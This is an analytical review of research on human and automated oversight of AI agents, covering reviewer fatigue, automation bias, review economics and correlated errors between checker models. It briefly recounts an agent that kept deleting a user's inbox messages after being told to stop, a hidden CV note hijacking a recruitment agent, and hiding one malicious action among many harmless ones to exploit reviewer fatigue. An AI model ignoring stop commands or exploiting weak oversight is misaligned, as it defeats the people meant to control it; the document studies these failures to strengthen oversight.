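For *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (2025), Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in active use and drew a diagram of each workflow with them. In four systems, no person could change the AI's output. Another four could act alone under certain conditions and otherwise left the decision to a person. Five needed a person's approval. In the remaining seven, a person led the work and could use the AI's output in it.

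One of the systems classifies insurance claims. If a claim is simple and the system is confident enough that the insurer should deny it, the system denies it without human review. Other claims go to an analyst. The customer can appeal a denial afterwards. The three-level rule would consider the effect on the customer as well as the difficulty of the claim and the system's confidence, so it might hold even a simple denial for approval.

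Another system estimates physical risk in people over 65 from videos of their exercises. One model turns the video into an animated skeleton, and a physiotherapist can ask for a new recording if the quality is poor. A second model then writes the risk report, which goes to the user without anyone reviewing it.

All four fully autonomous systems were subject to regulation, even though they had no human checkpoint. Most practitioners, however, could not name any best-practice guidelines for governing AI. Jorgensen and colleagues recruited these practitioners largely through their own networks and could not verify their accounts. The 20 cases show that organisations use very different arrangements, but not how common each one is or how well it works.

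### Before or after the decision takes effect?

Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, argues that review before a decision takes effect is usually the wrong control. He compares it to an 1865 British law that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of self-propelled vehicles. Much of AI's value is its speed, and having a person review every decision slows it to human pace. The distinctive danger, in his view, is the same error repeated many times. He thinks prior review deals with this less well than testing before launch, live monitoring and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt a faulty system.

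Palmer still wants human reviewers who are competent, independent and able to change the outcome, but he wants them to work across the whole system. He also wants people to have clear ways to contest a decision and get it corrected quickly. He suggests review by a different AI model as well, which would help only if the second model didn't share the first one's mistakes.

He quotes the opposing view from a 2025 resolution by the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities. In that view, human oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if a person can seek a remedy only after the decision has affected them.

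The best argument for that view is that some harm cannot be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi point out that no backup can undo a disclosure, and that someone may suffer serious harm before compensation arrives. Monitoring may stop an error from affecting a thousand people, but often only after the first few cases have revealed the problem. Attempts to stop an agent may also fail. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. A checkpoint enforced by software, rather than an instruction in ordinary language, could have held the first deletion.

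A system can't always wait for approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* considers actions whose deadline is shorter than the time a competent person needs to review them. For these actions, the organisation must either let the system act without individual approval or not automate them at all.

The two sides are closer than Palmer's comparison suggests. He accepts prior review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual. Anthropic, which made automated review the default in Claude Code for most users, still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. They still disagree about how large the exception should be. The answer depends on how much harm would remain after a correction and whether the reviewer would have caught the error. No correction would help after a letter had revealed one customer's illness to another, so review before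 release makes sense there, but only if the reviewer sees enough to notice the error.

### One error in two arrangements

Suppose a customer of the fictional insurer claims €6,500 for water damage. The customer's old policy paid at most €2,000 for this, but the renewed policy pays up to €8,000. Platform A finds the old policy and drafts a letter offering €2,000. Platforms B and C check the draft against the policy that A attached, and both accept it. Because both checks use the same wrong document, the platforms agree and no one is alerted to the error.

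In the first arrangement, the only checkpoint is A's permission prompt before each letter goes out. The employee sees the letter, the amount and a note that both checks passed. Nothing on the screen shows that a newer policy exists, so the employee approves the letter, and A's agent sends it and pays €2,000. If the customer complains, the insurer can pay the missing €4,500, though by then the customer may have cancelled the repairs. If the customer trusts the letter, nobody may ever notice the error.

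In the second arrangement, A must pass B and C a handoff record that includes the incident date, the policy dates and the source of each. Drafting and checking proceed without approval. Letters agreeing to pay a routine claim in full also go out without approval, but the insurer holds the payment until evening so that a person can cancel it. Refusals, large shortfalls and claims under new policies wait for a claims handler. The insurer also reviews 100 randomly chosen letters each day after they go out.

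A checkpoint at the first handoff now catches the same error. The software sends the case to a claims handler because the damage happened on 14 March and the attached policy ended on 28 February. The handler sees the customer's original claim beside the record and finds the renewed policy. A drafts a new letter, and B and C check it. The customer waits a few hours longer, but claims with matching dates proceed as usual.

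The date check would fail if the insurer's database gave the wrong end date for the old policy, because the record would then look consistent. The letter would still wait for a handler's approval, since it offers €4,500 less than the customer claimed. The handler could catch the error by looking for a renewal, but might instead accept the €2,000 limit as the explanation. If the handler approved the letter, it would have a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the later sample, after the customer had read it.

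## How well do people review, and how much can they review?

A checkpoint stops only the errors that its reviewer catches. Anthropic's 2026 experiment measured how many that was for 1,053 paid testers.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or rejected commands through permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the original. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

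Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The automated classifier in Claude Code blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so as a backstop they would have caught about 5% of them.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests, most of them harmless. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five dangerous commands out of six. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who click fastest.

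Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have checked commands less carefully than a developer who could lose a week's work. But people who know they are being watched may take more care than usual. The published figures also leave out how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so the comparison shows which of them caught more dangerous commands, but not which judged better overall.

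University researchers found a similarly low rate in a different task. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one job, a hidden note in a CV misled a recruitment assistant. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack.

People can do much better than this. In Yan's experiment, participants asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, or 68% excluding the disputed call to the airport. But seven of their 18 requests went beyond the task, and the prompts described each one in plain language. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad command among routine ones, which is closer to reviewing a mostly reliable system, where people rarely find faults and so have little reason to expect them.

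Users also find ways to avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let it run certain shell commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had acted without the user approving each action, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

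Software practitioners described the same pressures in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study that combined interviews with a survey. How closely they watched an agent depended on the risk of the task and their trust in the agent, but also on how much time they had and how tired they were.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, can affect even the first request a person reviews, whereas fatigue builds up over many. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, they follow the system's advice despite evidence against it. A claims handler makes an omission error if they release a wrong letter because platforms B and C flagged no problem. They make a commission error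 if they accept platform A's lower limit even though the renewed policy is on the screen.

Green compared 41 laws, guidance documents and related texts on government algorithms with research on how people use such systems. Twenty of the texts restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. A superficial human step can be enough to avoid that restriction, so an agency may add a person who merely signs off on the decisions.

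Another 14 stress the discretion of the person who decides. Discretion helps only if people override the algorithm in the right cases, and Green found that they usually don't. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode algorithms that recommended release, and detained more people as a result. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

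The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines it precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should understand how the system works, weigh other information, and have the authority to disagree. Green doubts that these conditions are enough. Judges already have the authority to disagree. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. However, Green reports one case in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

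Most of this research concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Nobody can look up the answer at the time, and the algorithm may predict better than the person checking it. Checking a claim letter against a policy is easier because the correct amount follows from documents the reviewer can read. So Green's evidence doesn't show that people will fail at every kind of review, but it does undermine the assumption that requiring a reviewer is enough to make oversight work. Green would require agencies to present evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review.

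### Does experience help?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers get worse with practice, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in. A handler who has not worked out a payment for two years may no longer recognise a wrong one, and rest, which cures fatigue, won't bring the skill back. New staff who have only ever reviewed drafts may never learn to recognise a wrong payment.

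Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train on users' approvals as a sign of good work, tired reviewers will reward output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. Later versions of the system may then be harder to review well.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already running. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change. They say better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because someone must still read them attentively. The argument is plausible, and the parts about automation in general draw on decades of research. The evidence on AI agents is newer and relies partly on users'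 own accounts. A direct test would follow people who oversee agents for a year or more and measure how well they can still do the underlying work.

The closest study to such a test tracks reviewers' behaviour but doesn't measure their skill. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub. It divided each person's reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest. Between the first tenth and the last, the share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical delay between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, which may mean that work was piling up.

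The reviewers may have approved more because the agents had improved. Yu and colleagues interpret the fall in comments as declining scrutiny, but better code would also attract fewer comments, and they had no direct measure of code quality. Their stronger evidence is that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, although the two rise together for any one person. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a second analysis of AI code review, also found a steady rise in approvals, but no decline in the language of the comments. The two studies are stronger evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed than that they became less careful.

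Among people who reviewed code from more than one vendor's agent, approval rates rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for Copilot, Codex and Devin. They fell for Cursor, but that figure comes from only ten reviewers. If the rise reflects a habit, people seem to carry it from one vendor's product to another.

### Where review has worked

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out 200 pieces of social science research, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In half the runs, the agents worked without interruption. In the other half, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for separating cause from coincidence, and publication. Three experts then judged the results without knowing which setup had produced each one. They found a critical failure in 72% of the uninterrupted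 runs and 16% of the others.

A further 80 runs tested the fixed code and human approval separately. With the fixed code, adding human approval cut failures from 35% to 20%. Without it, human approval cut them from 70% to 45%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the first difference is seven failures against four. The main experiment's supervised arm also included AI agents assigned to the approval points, so people may not account for all of its improvement. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success when a person refused to approve a flawed study, because the flawed claim went no further. That is a sensible way to measure safety, but a reviewer who rejected everything would also score very well.

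In one of their cases, the agents set out to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation, by comparing rural people with urban ones. A statistical test showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, which ruined the comparison. The agents' early drafts played this down, but later rounds of criticism made it prominent, and the human reviewer at the last approval point rejected the study. This reviewer had a few large decisions to make and a clear test result to read, whereas Anthropic's testers had a stream of commands to review.

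Better information can also help with individual approvals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the final request has no reason to object.

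They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer decided 12 cases, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests blocked | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
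| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the gain came from giving people more of the relevant facts. Organising those facts may have helped further, but the study was too small to confirm it. People took about twice as long with the better screens as with the plain one, and found them more demanding. The study also used only twelve decisions, half of them unsafe, so it is weak evidence of how well people review after hundreds of decisions in a week when almost every action is safe. The result still supports a shared checkpoint across several platforms, because the original instruction and the later action may be in different vendors' logs until somebody brings them together.

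*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual. The experiments above mostly used artificial tasks. Their detection rates ranged from about 9% to 76%, depending on the task, the screen and how common the faults were, so an insurer can't use any of them to predict how many wrong letters its own staff will catch.

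### More review can let more danger through

Even a good reviewer has limits. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when an automated guard sends more and more of an agent's actions to one person. The reviewer's reliability r is the chance of catching a dangerous action:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

Here, load is the number of actions the person has reviewed so far, and C is their capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each further review, to 0.8 at the 35th action and 0.5 at the 50th. From the 65th onwards it stays at 0.2.

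Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. The guard gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. A high threshold let dangerous actions run without review, while a low one used up the reviewer's attention on harmless actions before some of the dangerous ones arrived. For a reviewer with capacity C = 25, sending 64% of actions to review worked best, letting 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when all actions were sent. For a reviewer with twice the capacity, sending 72% worked best, letting 22% through, compared with 39% when all were sent.

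No people took part in Turan's study. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data, and the curve's shape produces the main result. To test whether reviewers agree on what is risky, Turan had three AI personas label the actions. One was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and they agreed only moderately. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found in simulations that the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, and that fewer prompts helped only if the important ones remained.

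The decline among Anthropic's testers supports the direction of Turan's curve, but they started at about 17%, far below the perfect score Turan gives a fresh reviewer. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. If most errors come from how people review even when fresh, cutting their workload will help less than the simulation suggests.

An attacker could also exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's model, such an attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions when the guard sent 88% of routine actions to review. When the guard sent 26%, the chance stayed at zero until about 100 harmless actions.

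### Prompts from several platforms add up

Vendors set their approval rules separately, but one person may have to answer all the prompts. Suppose three platforms each send the same employee 20 requests in a day. Each platform's administrator sees only that platform's 20 on the dashboard, which is below the capacity of 25 in Turan's example. The employee sees all 60, and under Turan's formula their reliability falls to 0.3 by the last one. If the most serious request comes from the platform they check last, it gets the least attention.

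Turan warns that fatigue compounds across many agents and that one reviewer cannot judge them all, but did not simulate this case. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they associate with multi-agent systems. Switching between products may add to the burden, since each has its own interface and its own terms for risk.

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, surveyed 1,488 US workers and linked excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools to mental fatigue, more errors and decision overload. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced this fatigue, and that the workers most at risk were using multiple tools or overseeing multiple agents. Many of these workers were also keen early adopters whom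 colleagues saw as high performers. They may have had heavier workloads to begin with, so the survey can't show that the number of tools caused the fatigue.

### When does review pay?

The insurer sends 1,000 letters a day, and 100 of them contain an error. Suppose that reviewing a letter costs $4 and releasing a wrong one costs $100 on average, in corrections, complaints and lost customers. Reviewing every letter then costs $4,000 a day. The errors would cost $10,000 if nobody caught any, so the reviewers must catch more than 40 of the 100 for the review to pay. In general, review pays when

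detection rate > cost of a review ÷ (error rate × cost of a released error)

which here is 4 ÷ (0.10 × 100), or 40%.

At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, the insurer would spend $4,000 a day to save $1,360. At the 75.8% rate that Hossain and colleagues measured with their best screen, it would save $7,580, a net gain of $3,580. Neither group was reading claim letters, but the comparison shows how much the insurer's return depends on this rate, which few organisations measure.

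The break-even detection rate rises as the AI improves. If only 5% of letters are wrong, reviewers must catch 80% of the errors to break even. At 4%, they must catch every error, and below that, reviewing every letter loses money. The insurer can respond by reviewing fewer letters and choosing them better. If a rule picks out 300 letters that contain 80 of the original 100 errors, reviewing them costs $1,200 and saves money as long as reviewers catch more than 15% of those 80 errors. The other 20 errors go out unreviewed, though a later sample may find some of them.

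Refusals also need their own calculation, because an average cost of $100 can hide a few very expensive mistakes. If wrongly refusing a claim costs $2,000 and one refusal in ten is wrong, review saves more than it costs at any detection rate above 2%.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates a similar trade-off in minutes and lets the reviewer choose how long to check. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if missed, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that level, a reviewer who knows the true error rate spends less time checking as the AI improves, so the work gets faster but the same share of drafts goes out with an error.

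Reviewers who think the AI is better than it is will check too little. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in short business briefs. When told that the drafting system made a tenth of its actual errors, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures than when told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. This supports the model's logic, but the experiment had no human reviewers.

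Some cost calculations leave out the detection rate. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied when software that moderates online content should send a case to a person. Their formula weighs the cost of a review against the cost of a missed error, and assumes that the person catches every error they receive. In their experiments, a review cost about 64% as much as a missed error. At that ratio, a person who caught fewer than about 64% of errors would not be worth consulting even if the software had been wrong in every case it sent them.

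### Keeping the detection rate up

A load limit caps how many items one person reviews before they stop or change task. It has to count items from every platform, so the organisation needs a shared queue or at least a shared total. The organisation must also decide what happens to the remaining items when a reviewer reaches the limit. They can wait or go to a colleague, but if they go out unreviewed, the limit removes the checkpoint on busy days.

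At a labour cost of $40 an hour, the insurer's $4 per letter pays for six minutes of review. Reviewing all 1,000 letters would take 100 hours a day, or about 14 people working seven hours each. Reviewing only the 300 selected letters would take 30 hours, so five people could each review 60. Turan's simulation can't show whether 60 a day is too many for one person, because its capacity figures are assumptions. The insurer can find out by comparing how many errors its own staff catch early and late in the day.

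Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires seeded errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. These should resemble real errors, including hard cases such as a payment calculated correctly from an expired policy. If all the seeded errors are obvious, the measured detection rate will be too high.

The test also needs enough seeded letters. A reviewer who catches 8 out of 20 has an observed detection rate of 40%, the insurer's break-even point, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 65%. With 40 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%. At five seeded letters a day, collecting 100 results takes 20 working days, so for most purposes the insurer will have to pool the results of several reviewers.

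A test of reviewers should record what they do as well as what they notice, because noticing an error doesn't stop it unless the reviewer acts. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they changed their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, hardly more than the 17% for correct outputs.

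The calculation should also include false alarms. At those rates of 44% and 10%, the insurer's reviewers would save $4,400 a day for $4,000 of work, but they would also hold back 90 correct letters. The $400 gain would disappear if sorting out each of those letters cost more than about $4.44.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss canaries (test letters) a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the results to judge performance. Staff who fear for their jobs may learn to spot the canaries, or reject anything doubtful to protect their scores.

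Rotation moves people between tasks before a habit sets in. Yu and colleagues recommend it for code review, together with a second look at long unbroken runs of approvals by one person. Neither they nor Mitchell and colleagues tested whether rotation raises the detection rate. Their evidence suggests that moving a handler from one platform's queue to another's may change little, since approval rates rose similarly for three vendors' agents. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would also keep skills in use. At the insurer, handlers could spend one morning a week working out claims by hand.

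The last remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen, and it leaves a record of the reviewer's independent view. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their work with algorithms. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. The method also loses much of the time the AI saves.

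In the water-damage case, the handler would start with the customer's claim and the insurer's records, and would find the policy in force on 14 March before working out a payment. That search gives them a better chance of finding the renewal than reading a letter that already states a €2,000 limit. If the review takes 15 minutes, it costs $10. For ordinary letters with a 10% error rate, it would break even only if the handler caught every error. The insurer would do better to keep this kind of review for refusals and large shortfalls, where a mistake costs far more than $100.

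## Does disagreement between models show a reviewer where to look?

If the insurer can't have a person review every letter, it needs a way to choose which ones to review. Platforms B and C already check every draft, so the insurer could send a letter to a claims handler whenever one platform accepts it and the other objects. It can apply this rule without knowing which letters are wrong, and when the platforms disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake.

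A reviewer learns much less from agreement. If B and C both accept a wrong letter, no one gets an alert. This is false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim. It happened in the water-damage case, where both platforms checked the draft against the same expired policy, and in Puglisi's test, where eight of nine AI platforms gave the same wrong answer.

### How often do two checkers miss the same error?

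Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the false-agreement rate from three numbers. Take only the letters that are wrong. Let p1 be the share of them that B accepts, p2 the share that C accepts, and FA the share that both accept. If the two checkers' errors were independent, FA would be p1 × p2. The covariance of the errors is the difference between the real overlap and this one, FA − p1·p2. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no event with probability p is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

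FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that arises because the checkers tend to fail on the same letters.

Suppose that B misses 10% of the insurer's 100 wrong letters a day and C misses 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5 wrong letters a day get past both checkers. If ρ is 0.26, the second term is 0.26 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 0.017. FA is then 0.022, so about 2.2 wrong letters a day get past both, more than four times as many as with independent errors. In the worst case, B misses every letter that C misses, and five wrong letters a day go out with two approvals. The checkers' individual miss rates are the same in all three cases.

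Gorbett and colleagues also define coverage, the share of the better checker's misses that the other checker exposes by disagreeing. Here, coverage is 1 − (FA ÷ p2), which is 90% if the errors are independent, about 56% if ρ is 0.26, and zero in the worst case.

Checkers also object to correct letters. If B and C each object to 5% of the 900 correct ones, again with a correlation of 0.26, an average day looks like this:

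| Verdicts | Letters | Wrong letters among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 825.6 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| One accepts, one objects | 73.9 | 10.6 | 14% |
| Both object | 100.6 | 87.2 | 87% |

Most of the wrong letters are in the last row, where the checkers agree. A rule that covered only disagreement would not apply to these letters, so the insurer also has to decide whether platform A redrafts them or a person sees them.

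About six in seven of the split letters are correct, so the handler will mostly see false alarms, which makes it harder to stay attentive. Reviewing these letters can still save money. At the earlier figures of $4 per review and $100 per released error, the handler needs to catch about 28% of the errors in this group to break even, compared with 40% when reviewing every letter.

### Do models from different vendors make different mistakes?

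Gorbett and colleagues found the correlation of 0.26 in experiments on 15 models from five families. All the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Each pair of models judged the same true or false claims. The researchers used both the models' own answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

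With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two models from different families. Yet false agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8% within them. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

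The benefit was so small because about half of the false agreement came from the formula's first term, which depends only on how often each model is wrong. Lowering the correlation reduced only the other half, by roughly one percentage point. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing that two models come from different families does little to help a buyer predict how often they will miss the same error.

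The insurer faces the same trade-off. Cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared misses from about 2.9 letters a day to 2.2. But if the insurer gets that lower correlation by replacing B with a checker that misses 15% of wrong letters instead of 10%, the shared misses are about 2.8 a day, and almost all of the benefit is lost. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving B's miss rate to 5% would reduce them to about 2.0.

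On average, disagreement exposed 39% or 43% of the better probe's errors, depending on the type of probe, compared with 56% in the insurer's example. However, the comparison of families used probes, whereas a company that buys three commercial products would compare written verdicts. The models also judged fixed claims from existing datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues point out that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another has written.

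Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. A second good model may therefore be less help with the errors that remain, although better models make fewer errors in total and so don't necessarily share more of them.

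Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. A checking platform can fail in the same way if it is no more accurate than the platform that wrote the draft.

Asking the same model twice is an even weaker check. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a study of models that interpret images and screens, a second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of its wrong clicks. A different model gave a better warning of errors but still shared some of the tendency to make them.

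### Do more models help?

An organisation could try to solve the problem by adding more checkers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the nine:

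effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here, k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges can't raise the result above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new judges make different errors.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered little of the accuracy the panel lost through correlated errors.

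All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. Independent judges of this accuracy would almost never have all given the same wrong answer. Some of the 29 may have been reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed and counted any answer that differed from the human majority's as wrong. Even so, an insurer could not treat approval by all nine judges as almost certain to be right.

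*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studied β, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. A system that must choose one of the models' answers, by vote or otherwise, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2.3%.

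Pairwise correlations can't reveal how often all the checkers fail together. Suppose three checkers, B, C and D, each miss two of four wrong letters. In the first case, B and C miss the first letter, B and D miss the second, C and D miss the third, and nobody misses the fourth. In the second case, all three miss the first letter, and each also misses a different one of the other three. Every pair shares exactly one miss in both cases, so the pairwise correlations are the same. But no letter gets past all three checkers in the first case, while one in four does in the second. An organisation with three or more checkers therefore has to count how often all of them fail together.

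Chen's ceiling doesn't apply to a human reviewer, who can reject every model's answer and write a new one. But the reviewer has to receive the case first. Disagreement will flag the case if the models are all wrong in different ways, but not if they all give the same wrong answer.

Even when one of the models is right, it can be hard to tell which. On a mix of easier tests, choosing the right model for each question would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing, and they achieved almost none of this gain. One, a model that had read a summary of each model's strengths, picked the best overall model every time.

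A test on Colombian law produced an even larger gap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

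Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's weak result to these shared errors. The models' unequal ability probably contributed too, since their scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and every vote counted the same. Still, the vote did much better than the average model, which scored about 75%, and only four of the 15 models beat it. Voting would have been a sensible choice for someone who didn't know which models were strongest.

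Models of similar ability tended to answer more alike than models from the same vendor. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. An insurer that buys the best model from each of three vendors may therefore get three models that make similar mistakes.

### When does consensus work?

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reached a more favourable result. It compared a panel of different models with repeated sampling, in which one model answers the same question several times and its most common answer is used. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one answer from each of four models produced the right result 12.5 percentage points more often than four answers from one of those models, on average. Both methods used the same number of answers and models of the same average ability, so the gain came from combining models that fail on different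 problems. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families.

The 12.5-point advantage amounts to fewer than four of the 30 problems, and it nearly vanished on the 2025 competition and on graduate-level science questions. A larger test gives firmer support. Liu had one model write 12 candidate solutions to each of 674 olympiad problems. The candidate that agreed most with the panel's answers was correct 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the most common answer among the 12.

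These results are compatible with the others because the studies made different comparisons. Liu's panel beat a single model asked repeatedly. The panels in the Kohli and Manrique studies either failed to beat their best member or barely beat it, and researchers could identify that member only after marking every member's answers. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when abilities are very unequal.

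The reliability of agreement also depends on the type of answer. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that make different mistakes seldom arrive at the same one. In another of Liu's mathematics tests, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong answers, so models choose the same one more often. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 76.9% of the time on the graduate-level science questions and 70.2% on a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question.

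Models may also share a misconception. Liu's panel was unanimously wrong on six of the 198 science questions, though two of these were marking errors. In one of the other four, every model gave the answer per mole for the energy involved in forming a compound, as textbooks usually do, but the expected answer was per gram. Additional models trained on the same textbooks would probably have done the same.

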